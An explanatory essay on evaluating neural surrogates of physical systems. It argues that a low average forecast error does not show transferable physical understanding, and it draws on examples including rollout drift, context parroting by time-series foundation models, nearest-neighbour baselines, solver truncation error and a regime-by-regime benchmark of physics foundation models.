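# Why a low average forecasting error does not show that a learned model has transferable physical understanding

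## What a forecasting score measures and what it leaves open

A surrogate is a learned model that predicts how a physical system evolves, in place of a numerical solver. A solver is a program that takes the system's equations, usually partial differential equations (which relate how a quantity changes in time to how it varies in space), and advances the state in small time steps. Solvers forecast the weather, compute the air flow around a car and simulate the motion of atoms in a liquid. They can be very slow, and an automatic search for a better wing shape may need thousands of runs. A neural network trained on a solver's output, or on observations, can give a comparable forecast much faster. Researchers now build such networks for fluids, weather, molecules and planetary orbits, and usually rank them by one number, the average forecast error over a set of test cases.

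The average forecasting error takes little computation and is often useful. It does not show whether a model would still forecast correctly under conditions absent from its training data, which is often what a scientist or engineer wants to know.

### How a surrogate trains and how it forecasts

Köhler (2026) describes the standard procedure in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*. The modeller chooses an equation, a solver, a grid and a time step, draws a set of starting states, and runs the solver from each. Each run produces a trajectory, a sequence of states $u_0, u_1, u_2, \dots$ at regular time intervals. Pairs of successive states are the training data. The network $f$ receives $u_n$, and an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to bring $f(u_n)$ as close as possible, on average, to $u_{n+1}$. The usual measure of closeness is the mean squared error.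 The solver is called the reference solver because its output is treated as the truth.

A network that predicts one step can forecast many by repeatedly taking its own output as its next input, which produces a rollout. From the second step on, the network starts from its own slightly wrong state instead of one that the solver produced. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) separates two effects on the error during a rollout. Each step adds new error, here called the local error, which is measured against the true evolution from the state the model has reached. The model's own dynamics also amplify or damp the error already present. Single-step training controls the local error but not the amplification, so models with similar one-step accuracy can drift away from the truth at quite different rates.

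Ranking models by one-step error can put a worse long-range forecaster first. In *APEBench*, Koehler, Westermann and colleagues (2024) took the equation for a profile that moves along a line at constant speed without changing shape. They trained about the simplest network possible, with two adjustable numbers: a weight for each grid point and a weight for its right-hand neighbour. A textbook numerical scheme has the same form, with both weights derived by hand. The network trained on single steps beat the textbook scheme for the first 13 steps of a rollout and then diverged. When trained on 20-step rollouts instead, it was still ahead after 30 steps, though its error on the first step was 11% larger.

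### The test set and the relative error

Researchers test a network by splitting the available cases at random into a training set and a test set, then computing the score on the test set only. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a random split makes both sets samples from the same distribution, so the test is in-distribution. It detects a network that has only memorised its training cases, because memorised answers do not help with new ones. An out-of-distribution test uses cases outside the range of the training data, such as a faster flow, a rougher starting state or a longer time step. A regime is a range of conditions in which a system behaves in one characteristic way.

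Testing a model on held-out simulation data may not prevent it from scoring well by memorising. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) describes a case in which all the data came from one long run. Neighbouring states in such a run are nearly identical, so a random split puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. On that split, the network reached an $R^2$ (the share of variation that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect) of 0.98 for the electron fraction of the simulated matter and at least 0.87 for the changes in energy. On a separate run not used in training, $R^2$ was still at least 0.90 for the electron fraction but fell to between 0.06 and 0.32 for the changes in energy. Adding a second simulation to the training data made the energy forecasts worse. When used inside the live simulation, a network with an $R^2$ of 0.98 on individual calls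 ended the run within two steps.

For fields such as velocity or temperature the common score is the relative L2 error. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, write it as

$$E=\frac{1}{|S|\,|H|}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{t\in H}\frac{\lVert \hat u_{i,t}-u_{i,t}\rVert_2}{\lVert u_{i,t}\rVert_2}$$

Here $\hat u_{i,t}$ is the forecast for test trajectory $i$ at time $t$, and $u_{i,t}$ is the reference solver's field. $S$ is the set of test trajectories and $H$ the set of forecast times. The double bars denote the size of a field, which is the square root of the sum of its squared grid values. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of zero everywhere scores exactly 1. A score of 0.01 means that the error is, on average, 1% of the size of the true field. Dividing each frame's error by the size of the true field before averaging keeps energetic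 trajectories from dominating the result.

A squared-error score gives most weight to the components of the field with the largest amplitude, which in many flows are the large, smooth structures. A ripple of wavenumber $k$ (the number of waves that fit into the domain) adds the square of its amplitude error to the score. The same error counts $k^2$ times as much in the squared error of the field's gradient, and gradients govern friction, heat flux and dissipation. Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, concludes that a surrogate can have an excellent L2 error and still get the relevant physics systematically wrong. Networks also tend to learn fine ripples last. When he trained a network to fit a sum of four sine waves of equal amplitude, the finest wave took 158 times as many training steps as the coarsest. Special input encodings reduce this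 problem if the modeller knows the relevant wavenumbers beforehand. The problem hardly matters for heat conduction and other smoothing processes, because their true solutions have little fine structure.

In *Do Better Scores Mean Better Physics?*, Chakraborty and Chen (2026) studied the flow around an airfoil, for which they had both simulations and laboratory measurements. One network had a lower velocity error than the reference model but a substantially higher error in the energy of the velocity fluctuations. The two measures can therefore rank models differently, though a single benchmark is little evidence of how often they do.

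### One average, many regimes

The score in the formula above is an aggregate error: one number for many cases. Suppose a test set holds $N$ cases, of which $N_r$ belong to regime $r$, and let $e_i$ be the error on case $i$. Sorting the sum by regime gives

$$E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_i=\sum_r w_r E_r,\qquad w_r=\frac{N_r}{N}$$

where $E_r$ is the mean error within regime $r$. The weights $w_r$ are simply shares of the test set. They depend on how somebody sampled the starting states, parameters and times, and a different sampling plan would give the same model a different score. The same algebra holds for averages over regions, variables or forecast times.

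Errors are never negative, so no single term can exceed the total, and $E_r$ is at most $E/w_r$. This is the only limit that the aggregate error places on the error in a particular regime. If the aggregate error is 1%, the average error could be as high as 2% in a regime that makes up half the test set, and as high as 100% in a regime that makes up one case in a hundred. The aggregate error places no limit on the error in a regime absent from the test set.

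If regimes occur in the same proportions in use as in the test set, $E$ is the right estimate of a surrogate's average error in use, and a breakdown by regime is a refinement. Relying on the average is most defensible when the task requires only interpolation between familiar cases. Duraisamy traces many of the benchmark successes of surrogates to such problems, where the solution varies smoothly with the parameters and any competent approximation method does well. $E$ is not enough when the mix of regimes in use differs from the mix in the test, or when the claim is about generality. Developers of physics foundation models (surrogates pretrained on many kinds of simulation and meant for reuse across them) claim generality, which is why Chu and colleagues object to ranking these models by a single average.

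### Many rules fit the same data

Breaking down the error by regime helps only for regimes in the test set. Data from a limited range of states constrain a rule's predictions within that range but not outside it. Two rules that agree throughout the range will have the same error on any training or test set drawn from it, even if they disagree elsewhere, so more data from that range will not distinguish them.

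Geirhos and colleagues based their account of shortcut learning on this point, bringing together failures that researchers had described under separate names. In their toy example, a network learned to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve the task: judging by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three would pass the in-distribution test, which had the same arrangement. The network had learned position, and it did no better than chance when the shapes moved to other corners. In a medical case they cite, a network detected pneumonia in X-ray images partly by recognising the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and taking into account how common pneumonia was there. It did poorly on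 scans from new hospitals.

For a surrogate, a shortcut is a rule that predicts well on the training and test data but is not the rule that generates the system's behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues ask that an out-of-distribution test have a well-defined right answer. This requirement is easier to meet for simulated physics than for images, because the reference solver provides the answer in every regime it can compute.

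Training favours shortcuts like the hospital one because they raise the score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) instead considers models with equally good test scores, and calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many such models. One of its examples is a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. In the early weeks, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$, and the case counts determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.2 per day with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.1 per day, and so does a rate of 0.6 with two infectious days. The two versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak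 and the second about 1.5%. Which version a fit returns depends on arbitrary choices such as the starting guess for $D$. The equations in this example are the true ones, so the ambiguity does not come from a poor choice of model.

Such ties matter for networks that learn a system's dynamics from scratch. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the argument for systems whose long-term behaviour can depend on where they start, such as a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. Under mild conditions, infinitely many models reproduce the observed valley with zero error and are wrong by at least some fixed amount elsewhere. In experiments with a two-valley oscillator, three common types of model reproduced the valley they had trained on but failed in the other, however much data from the first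 valley the researchers added. The same architectures learned both valleys without difficulty when trained on data from both. When the researchers took models that already reproduced both valleys and trained them further on one, the error in the other rose about twentyfold, while the error in the one used for training stayed about the same.

The proof has an exception. If the modeller supplies a list of candidate terms for the equation and the right ones are on it, a single trajectory is usually enough to recover the system everywhere. When a needed term was missing, the result was at best locally correct. Generalizing beyond the data therefore depends on an assumption about the form of the law. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, have since built milder assumptions into networks, including that a control parameter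 acts on only a few terms of the equations. Their models forecast regimes beyond a tipping point without any data from those regimes, within a range whose limit the paper derives. Learned models can therefore transfer, but an in-distribution score is no evidence that they do, because a model without the helpful assumptions can score just as well.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, reject the general rule that a better in-distribution score means better performance on unfamiliar data, although some machine-learning researchers have suggested that the score is a good guide in practice because the two often improve together. They trained several networks to answer questions about pictures and forced them to rely on different visual clues, and the networks gave the same answers on most of the validation data. D'Amour and colleagues measured the relation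 directly for 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure that differed only in which of several near-equivalent genetic markers they used. The rank correlation between accuracy on the original British population and on a different population was 0.135, close to no relation. Neither study concerns physical forecasting, where the strength of the relation has to be measured case by case.

### A pendulum that always keeps the same time

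A pendulum illustrates the argument. The angle $\theta$ of an ideal pendulum on a rod of length $\ell$ obeys $\ddot\theta=-(g/\ell)\sin\theta$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For small angles, $\sin\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$. Replacing $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$ gives a period of $T_0=2\pi\sqrt{\ell/g}$ at every amplitude, whereas the true period grows with amplitude.

Imagine a model that has learned the small-swing pendulum and always predicts $T_0$. At an amplitude of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) the true period is $1.0025\,T_0$, and the model is off by 0.25%. At 2 radians (about 115 degrees) the true period is about $1.33\,T_0$ and the error is about 25%. The aggregate error depends on the mixture:

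| Share of small swings in the test set | Share of large swings | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.25% |
| 98% | 2% | 0.74% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0% | 100% | about 25% |

The model is the same in every row. A reader who sees only the 0.74% cannot tell whether the model is slightly wrong on every swing or badly wrong on one in fifty. A second model might have the right dependence on amplitude but be off by 1% on every swing. The constant-period model has a lower average error than this second model on the first two test sets, but a higher one once large swings make up more than about 3% of the cases. The choice of test set therefore determines which model ranks higher.

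Unlike in the two-valley example, very precise data on small pendulum swings would distinguish the two rules, $\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. At 0.2 radians, their forces differ by 0.7%. But training stops at some tolerance, and a discrepancy below it has the same effect as no discrepancy. At 2 radians, the straight-line rule $\theta$ gives a force 2.2 times the correct value.

The forecast horizon also matters, even when the regime stays the same. If the predicted period is 0.25% too short, the predicted bob is half a cycle out of step after about 200 small swings, so it is on the left when the real one is on the right. The period error is much larger for the large swings, so the same mismatch appears after two.

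### What "transferable physical understanding" will mean

Low error and understanding are different things, but the second needs a definition that somebody can test. Here it means correct forecasts when one of the following changes:

- the regime, as when a model trained on small swings has to forecast large ones;
- the horizon, as when a rollout runs much longer than anything in training;
- a parameter of the system, such as a longer rod or weaker gravity;
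- the task, as when the question is no longer where the bob will be but what force acts on it.

The definition allows for degrees of transfer, so a surrogate may transfer to new parameters but fail on long horizons. The changes can also overlap. Köhler warns that researchers often confuse a test of long rollouts with a test of new states, because a long rollout tends to carry the model into states that the training data did not cover. A failure at step 500 may come from accumulated error, unfamiliar states, or both.

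Duraisamy calls a similar notion "predictivity", meaning accuracy on physically relevant quantities under longer horizons, shifted conditions or finer resolution. He distinguishes it from utility, which is how much computation a model saves compared with a good conventional solver. A surrogate that produces correct long-run averages of a turbulent flow can be useful even if it cannot predict what the flow will do next.

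Other researchers want a network to contain the governing law in some form, as well as behave correctly. Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning*, looked for signs of this in two kinds of network trained on fluid flow. They computed how a small training update based on the flow at one moment would change the forecasts at other moments. The equations of the flow are the same at all times, so in a network that had learned them, an update at one time should affect the forecasts at every other. In their networks, the effect shrank quickly as the moments grew further apart, and an update from one flow hardly affected forecasts for flows with a different kind of starting state. They conclude that the networks had not internalised a common law. The measurement is indirect, since a network could in principle store many local rules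 that together forecast correctly. A network may also predict planetary positions well but contain no force law that it could apply to another problem.

Researchers disagree about what counts as "understanding". Teney and colleagues treat each set of clues that solves a task as a different understanding of it, even if no human would choose those clues. Geirhos and colleagues are stricter. They adapt a rule from animal psychology and advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its performance. The behavioural definition is loose by comparison, since an enormous table of stored cases that covered every regime would satisfy it. But a model that fails the behavioural definition also fails the stricter ones, because a model that forecasts wrongly once a pendulum's swings get larger does not have the law of the pendulum in any form it can use.

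## Forecasters that copy the past or the solver's errors

An old and practical way to forecast is to find a recorded state that resembles the present one and predict that what followed it will happen again. This technique needs no equation of motion, yet it has beaten trained neural networks on several benchmarks. A low error on those benchmarks is therefore no evidence that a network has learned an equation of motion.

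The crudest of these forecasters is persistence, which predicts that nothing will change. Its error is low when the time step is short, so a surrogate's one-step error is hard to interpret without the persistence error beside it. For a sine wave that moves one wavelength in 1,000 steps, repeating the current profile gives a relative L2 error of 0.6% on the next step, so a surrogate with an error of 0.5% has learned very little. If the wave moves one wavelength in 100 steps, persistence has an error of 6%, and 0.5% is a respectable result.

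### Context parroting

Time-series foundation models are networks pretrained on very large collections of time series from many fields. Given a stretch of a new series, called the context, they can continue it without further training. Some of these models forecast chaotic systems well without having been trained on those systems. In *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024), Yuanzhao Zhang and William Gilpin noticed that one of them, Chronos, often did so by copying a passage from earlier in the context.

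Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, turned this observation into a forecasting rule. Given a context $x_1,\dots,x_L$, the rule works as follows:

1. Take the last $D$ values of the context as the pattern to match.
2. Compare the pattern with every run of $D$ consecutive values that ends at or before position $L-D$. The distance between two runs is the square root of their summed squared differences.
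3. Choose the run with the smallest distance, and call the position of its last value $s$.
4. Copy the values that followed it, $x_{s+1},\dots,x_L$, as the forecast.
5. If the forecast has to be longer, repeat the copied passage.

If the context has 512 values and the best match ends at position 400, the forecast cycles through values 401 to 512. The rule has no trained parameters, and its accuracy depends little on the choice of $D$.

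They tested the rule on 135 chaotic systems of three to six variables, from fields such as neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 every Lyapunov time. Each model received 512 values of a single variable, sampled 30 times per Lyapunov time, and forecast the next 300. They compared the rule with Chronos (200 million parameters), Chronos-Bolt, Time-MoE, TimesFM-2.0 (500 million parameters), Moirai-2.0, and DynaMix, a much smaller network pretrained on chaotic systems.

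Copying had the lowest average error. The table compares it with four of the models. The series have a standard deviation of 1, so always forecasting the long-run mean would give a mean squared error of about 1. The last column shows how much the forecast distribution of states differs from the true one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match).

| Method | Lyapunov times before the forecast fails | Mean absolute error at one Lyapunov time | Mean squared error at one Lyapunov time | Mismatch of distributions |
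|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rule | 2.15 | 0.233 | 0.164 | 0.122 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.297 | 0.268 | 0.173 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.377 | 0.315 | 0.354 |
| TimesFM-2.0 | 1.07 | 0.440 | 0.394 | 0.345 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.491 | 0.473 | 0.346 |

The spread around each mean absolute error is about 0.2, so these averages do not imply that copying is more accurate on every system. Copying also needed about a millionth of the computation that Chronos did.

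Results were more mixed on four larger systems. For the vortices that form behind a cylinder in a flow, copying had a mean absolute error of 0.403 at 50 steps, slightly worse than Moirai (0.382) and Time-MoE (0.394). Copying came first on heartbeat recordings and on a network of electronic circuits, and tied with Moirai on a set of coupled oscillators. It was the only method among the best three on every task and measure.

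Chronos probably copies because of its design. It sorts the values of a series into bins, treats each bin as a word, and uses a language model's architecture. Language models develop circuits called induction heads, which complete the sequence "A B … A" with "B". Copying a passage is the same operation with a longer pattern. The forecasts of Time-MoE and TimesFM instead flatten out towards the mean. Their developers trained them on squared error, which favours flat forecasts when the timing is uncertain, because an oscillation of the right size but random timing has twice the squared error of a flat line at the mean. A model can therefore do worse than the copying rule even if it doesn't copy.

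Zhang and Gilpin conclude that a model that cannot beat copying has arguably failed to learn the physics of the system. But beating copying does not show that a model has learned the physics. Moirai's small lead on the vortices, for instance, is not evidence that it has learned fluid dynamics. Zhang and Gilpin recommend adding tasks where copying doesn't help, such as inferring an unmeasured parameter or forecasting a system after a parameter change that qualitatively changes its behaviour.

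### When copying works and when it stops working

Copying the past can be a sound way to forecast a deterministic system, because the same state always has the same future, whatever law governs it. Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, a long enough run of values of one variable determines the state of the whole system. So if the last $D$ values nearly match an earlier run, the values that followed that run are a good forecast of the next ones. Researchers in nonlinear dynamics have forecast this way since the 1980s, usually by combining several near matches instead of copying one.

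The quality of the forecast depends on how closely the system returns to an earlier state. Suppose its states fill a set of dimension $d$, which need not be a whole number. The number of context points within a distance $\epsilon$ of the present state is then proportional to $L\epsilon^d$. The nearest point lies about where this number reaches one, so its distance shrinks as

$$\epsilon\propto L^{-1/d}$$

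and the one-step error of the copied forecast shrinks in the same proportion. If $d$ is 2, a context four times as long halves the error. If $d$ is 6, halving the error takes 64 times as much context, and if $d$ is 20, about a million times. When Zhang and Gilpin measured the exponent for each of their systems, its rank correlation with $1/d$ was about 0.85.

This result weakens one argument that pretrained models learn physical laws, because copying also makes the error fall as a power of the context length. In 2024, Liu and colleagues reported this pattern in the one-step error of language models on dynamical systems and took it as a sign that the models learn governing principles.

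In a chaotic system, even a close match is useful only for a limited time. A mismatch $\epsilon$ grows as $e^{t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the Lyapunov time, and reaches a tolerance $\Delta$ after a time $\tau\ln(\Delta/\epsilon)$. Doubling the context therefore lengthens the useful forecast by $\tau\ln 2/d$, or about a third of a Lyapunov time if $d$ is 2.

Copying works poorly when the context is too short to contain a near match. Chronos beat the copying rule on short contexts, possibly by continuing the local trend, so it does not only copy. Copying also fails when the system changes, because the same state no longer has the same future. *Noise Titration* (2026) tested newer models, including Chronos-2, on chaotic systems and on variants whose parameters drifted or switched. On the chaotic systems, a trained model called FERN had errors 10 to 100 times lower than any foundation model, and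 the foundation models did even worse when parameters changed. The gap was much smaller on non-chaotic series, where the recent past is a good guide. This pattern is consistent with copying but does not establish it, since any method that relies on the recent past would do worse when the parameters change.

A pretrained model may also have memorized the test series. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a count of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 time-series models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's pretraining data. An overlap of 0.1% can shift the average percentage error by 8 to 29 points. Newly simulated series avoid this problem, but a model can still copy from the context.

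Forecasts made by copying also repeat themselves forever, which a chaotic trajectory never does. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, showed that copying is one member of a family of lookup rules, which they found by simplifying DynaMix step by step. Let $z_t$ be the present state, $c$ the nearest state in the context, and $c'$ the state that came after $c$. The next state in the forecast is

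$$z_{t+1}=c'+\alpha\,(z_t-c)$$

If $\alpha=0$, the forecast copies the recorded state $c'$. Hemmer and colleagues proved that every such forecast ends in a repeating cycle. If $\alpha=1$, the forecast takes the same step as its neighbour did, so its distance from the record stays constant. If $\alpha$ is slightly above 1, the distance grows until another recorded state is nearer, and the rule can generate chaos.

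They fitted the rule to 54 chaotic systems in two ways. Minimising the one-step error mostly gave values of $\alpha$ below 1, where the rule cannot produce chaos. Matching the long-run distribution of states gave a median $\alpha$ of 1.01. The rates at which small errors grow in the true systems correlated at 0.90 with the rates in the rules fitted to the distribution, but only at 0.18 with those in the rules fitted to one-step error. Yet the two sets of rules did not differ significantly in error over the first ten steps, so short-term accuracy did not show which rules had the right dynamics.

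Even the rule with $\alpha$ near 1.01 is a lookup in the context and contains no law specific to the system. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1.006 for every system, it performed about as well as models trained separately on each one. The rule depends on the context covering the relevant states. In one test, the context showed an oscillator on its regular cycle, but the forecast started from a state off the cycle. Neither $\alpha=0$ nor $\alpha=1$ reproduced the oscillator's approach to the cycle. Refitting the rule to a short trajectory that included the approach helped, though a mismatch remained.

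Networks can also do more with the context than copy it. Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Forecasting*, regard it as an open question whether existing foundation models learn general strategies of this kind. They built small networks that fit a rule for the next step to the context each time they make a forecast. They trained the networks on easier parameter values, tested them on harder ones, and included persistence among the baselines. For the equation describing a substance that drifts with a current while spreading out, a network with 17 parameters was enough, and the researchers could read the ratio of drift to spreading off its fitted weights. The ratio converged to the correct value even for systems outside the training range, and copying a passage could not have supplied that value. This case was favourable because the network's form matched the equation. On a chaotic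 equation, a larger network of the same type put too much energy into fine ripples.

### Narrow and wide starting conditions

Surrogates trained on many separate simulations can benefit from something similar to copying, because a test trajectory may closely resemble a training trajectory from another run. *An Extensible Benchmark Suite for Learning to Simulate Physical Systems* (Otness, Gjoka and colleagues, 2021) showed that this resemblance depends on how researchers choose the starting conditions. Narrow sampling varies only a few numbers, even if the state consists of thousands, while wide sampling varies about as many numbers as the state contains.

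The benchmark has four systems: a single spring, a wave on a line, a fluid flowing through a channel past circular obstacles, and a sheet of 100 particles joined by springs. The wave has 125 grid points, but every run starts from a single pulse of random height and width, so two numbers determine the whole run. The flow past one obstacle depends on three numbers, the obstacle's radius and the two coordinates of its centre, and the flow past four obstacles depends on twelve. The starting state of the sheet takes 180 numbers to describe, because each of its 90 movable particles is displaced at random in two directions.

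Otness and colleagues compared several kinds of neural network with nearest-neighbour prediction, which finds the most similar states in the training data and forecasts that the present state will change as they did. In the narrow cases, including the flow past one obstacle, nearest-neighbour prediction beat most of the networks. With four obstacles, nearest-neighbour prediction and the simpler networks became less accurate, and only larger networks kept the error near its earlier level.

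A rough estimate explains the difference. If $N$ training flows are spread evenly over the possible values of $k$ numbers, the typical gap between neighbouring flows is a fraction $N^{-1/k}$ of the full range, the same law as for copying but with $k$ in place of $d$. For the largest training set, which had 100 flows, the gap with one obstacle is about 0.2 of the range, so the training data usually contain a flow similar to a new one. With four obstacles the gap is about 0.7, and reducing it to 0.2 would take 100 million flows.

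Narrow sampling therefore lets a method "bypass the physics", as Otness and colleagues put it. The method only has to learn how the flow pattern varies with the size and position of one circle, and it can interpolate between stored patterns. To handle a channel of a different shape, it would also need to learn how pressure and velocity affect each other at each point.

An out-of-distribution test does not always expose a forecaster that copies its training data. When Otness and colleagues increased the amplitude of the single spring beyond the training range, the error of nearest-neighbour prediction rose sharply, while some of the networks did only slightly worse. But when they made the obstacles in the channel smaller than any in training, the error did not rise measurably for any method, including nearest-neighbour prediction. They attribute this to the small number of quantities that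 varied. When only three numbers vary, moving one of them outside its training range may still leave the test easy.

They recommend including nearest-neighbour prediction in every such benchmark to measure how well memorisation alone performs. If its score is close to a network's, the test cannot show that the network has learned more than interpolation, and the researchers need to vary the starting conditions more widely. This comparison works for any network, although the rankings are dated and the fluid test used only five evaluation flows for each setting.

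More recent networks may also rely on similar stored cases. Amarel and colleagues repeated their influence measurements with training updates designed to improve the conservation of total mass and energy. Although this conservation holds for every state of the flow, the updates again mostly affected forecasts for nearby moments of similar flows.

### Learning the solver's error

A solver replaces each derivative in an equation with a formula that uses the values at neighbouring grid points, and the formula leaves out an infinite series of small terms. The resulting discrepancy is the truncation error, which depends on the formula, the grid spacing and the shape of the solution. For example, the simplest formula for the slope of $u$ on a grid with spacing $h$ gives

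$$\frac{u_i-u_{i-1}}{h}=\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}-\frac{h}{2}\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}+\cdots$$

The Burgers equation, $\partial_t u+u\,\partial_x u=\nu\,\partial_x^2 u$, describes a steepening wave smoothed by a viscosity $\nu$. Because $u$ multiplies the slope, the leading part of the truncation error acts as an additional viscosity of $uh/2$.

The solver's error is normally present in both the training and test data, because the same solver produces both. Suppose the solver's fields differ from the exact solution by 3%. A surrogate that reproduces the solver's output perfectly, including its mistakes, has zero test error. A model that solved the equation exactly would have a test error of about 3% and rank below the surrogate. Learning the truncation error therefore lowers the test error, and more test data from the same solver would not reveal the problem.

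In *What You See is Not What You Get*, Mohan, Chattopadhyay and Miller (2024) studied how this affects hybrid models, in which a network supplies one missing term of an otherwise known equation. For the Burgers equation, the missing term was the viscosity. They produced the training data with the simple slope formula above. One hybrid used the same formula for its known part, and the other used a much more accurate, sixth-order formula. The networks, training procedure and data were the same for both.

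The hybrid with the more accurate formula did much worse. It produced unphysical oscillations even on the training run, which started from a step of height 2. In tests of both hybrids on steps of height 3 to 15, its forecast blew up at height 13. The hybrid with the simple formula remained stable, but it misplaced the wave front, and its error grew with the height of the step.

The size of the truncation error helps explain this. The true viscosity was 0.03 and the grid spacing 0.063, so at a velocity of 2 the simple formula adds a viscosity of about 0.063, twice the true value. The matched hybrid had this extra viscosity built into its known part. In the other hybrid, the network had to supply both the true viscosity and the extra viscosity. The extra viscosity grows with velocity, reaching about 0.31 at a velocity of 10, but the network had trained only on velocities up to 2.

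Mohan and colleagues found a similar contrast for a version of the Korteweg–de Vries equation that describes tsunami waves near the equator. In this case, the network supplied the term that moves the waves along. To measure instability, they calculated how much each hybrid can amplify a small error over a whole forecast. Under the training conditions, the largest amplification was about 20 for the matched hybrid and 60 for the mismatched one. When they raised the wave speed from 2.5 to 4.5, it rose to about 25 for the matched hybrid and 100 for the mismatched one.

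These experiments are limited because each hybrid was trained on a single run, the grid spacing never changed, and high-order formulas are prone to ripples near steep fronts even without a network. Mohan and colleagues state that they ruled out combinations of formulas that were unstable by themselves. They also expect solver errors to affect purely neural surrogates, especially foundation models, whose training data mix the output of many solvers, but they did not test either kind of model.

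The corresponding check is to compare the surrogate with a different solver, or with the same solver on a finer grid. Two grids are often enough to estimate the truncation error. If a solver's error falls to a quarter when the grid spacing is halved, the difference between the two runs is three quarters of the coarse run's error. A surrogate trained on the coarse run may match that run much more closely than the coarse run matches the exact solution. Its low score then measures how well it imitates the solver, so the finer run is needed to judge how well it solves the equation. In a chaotic system, the solutions from two accurate solvers eventually diverge, so this comparison has to use short forecasts or long-run statistics. Reproducing a solver's errors may be harmless for an engineer who only wants a faster version of that solver.

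## Five physics foundation models tested regime by regime

An average error for a physics foundation model combines results from different equations, starting states and time steps. Chu and colleagues built a benchmark, PhysBiasBench, that varies these conditions separately and reports an error for each combination. Accuracy varied widely across the combinations. The models may lack some of the physics, or some equations may be harder to forecast. The benchmark's tables help distinguish between these explanations.

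### The models and the test grid

The benchmark covers five models, all built on transformers, the architecture behind language models. DPOT learned during pretraining to forecast from inputs with added noise. Poseidon learned from about 80,000 simulated fluid flows and takes the length of the time step as an input. GPhyT estimates how fast each field is changing, and a simple numerical formula uses that estimate to compute the next state. MORPH accepts data in one, two or three dimensions. MPP (Multiple Physics Pretraining) maps the variables of different systems into one shared representation.

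Each model comes in four variants: a medium-sized network trained from scratch, and small, medium and large pretrained networks. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained networks, meaning they trained them further on the benchmark's data. The results therefore show how well pretraining prepares a network to learn from new data, not how well it forecasts without further training.

There are eight equations, each on a grid of 64 by 64 points:

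- Fisher–KPP, for a population that spreads and grows to a limit;
- Gray–Scott, for two reacting chemicals;
- Swift–Hohenberg, for the formation of patterns;
- Burgers, in two dimensions;
- decaying turbulence, in a fluid that nothing stirs;
- Kolmogorov flow, in a fluid stirred by a wave-shaped force;
- Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, a chaotic equation for unstable flame fronts;
- the wave equation.

For each equation, the researchers simulated runs of 100 frames at five levels of initial complexity, for example with one to five bumps in the starting field. They varied the time step by keeping every frame, every second frame, and so on up to every fifth. The training data contain only three of the 25 combinations:

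| Starting state | Every frame | Every 2nd | Every 3rd | Every 4th | Every 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | both new | new start | new start | new start | both new |
| Simple | new step | **seen** | new pairing | new pairing | new step |
| Medium | new step | new pairing | **seen** | new pairing | new step |
| Complex | new step | new pairing | new pairing | **seen** | new step |
| Most complex | both new | new start | new start | new start | both new |

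The three training mixtures are the same size. One draws mostly on the simple seen combination, one draws equally on all three seen combinations, and one draws mostly on the complex one. A model receives five frames and forecasts the next ten, then five more beyond the length it was trained on. With five models, four variants, eight equations, three mixtures, 25 combinations and five ways of choosing the forecast horizon, the benchmark yields 60,000 errors, each averaged over 50 test trajectories. The equations' coefficients stay fixed, so testing transfer to new parameters would require other experiments.

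### Four ratios

Let $E(m,p,c)$ be the relative L2 error of model $m$ on equation $p$ in combination $c$, averaged over ten forecast frames unless stated otherwise. Four ratios summarise the results:

$$\text{PDEBias}=\frac{E(m,p)}{\text{mean}_{p'}\,E(m,p')}\qquad \text{ShiftDamage}=\frac{E(m,p,c)}{\text{mean}_{c'\in\text{seen}}\,E(m,p,c')}$$

$$\text{RolloutAmplification}=\frac{E_{\text{10 frames}}}{E_{\text{first frame}}}\qquad \text{PretrainingGain}=100\times\frac{E_{\text{scratch}}-E_{\text{pretrained}}}{E_{\text{scratch}}}$$

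The medium pretrained MORPH had a first-frame error of 0.060 on the wave equation and a ten-frame error of 1.33, a RolloutAmplification of 22. Its mean ten-frame error over the eight equations was 0.54, so its PDEBias for the wave equation was 2.5. The average error with the equal mixture was 0.225 on seen combinations and 0.428 on new time steps, a ShiftDamage of 1.9. Starting from pretrained weights cut Poseidon's error on decaying turbulence from about 0.58 to 0.12 on the seen combinations, a PretrainingGain of 79%. Over all 25 combinations, the gain was 38%.

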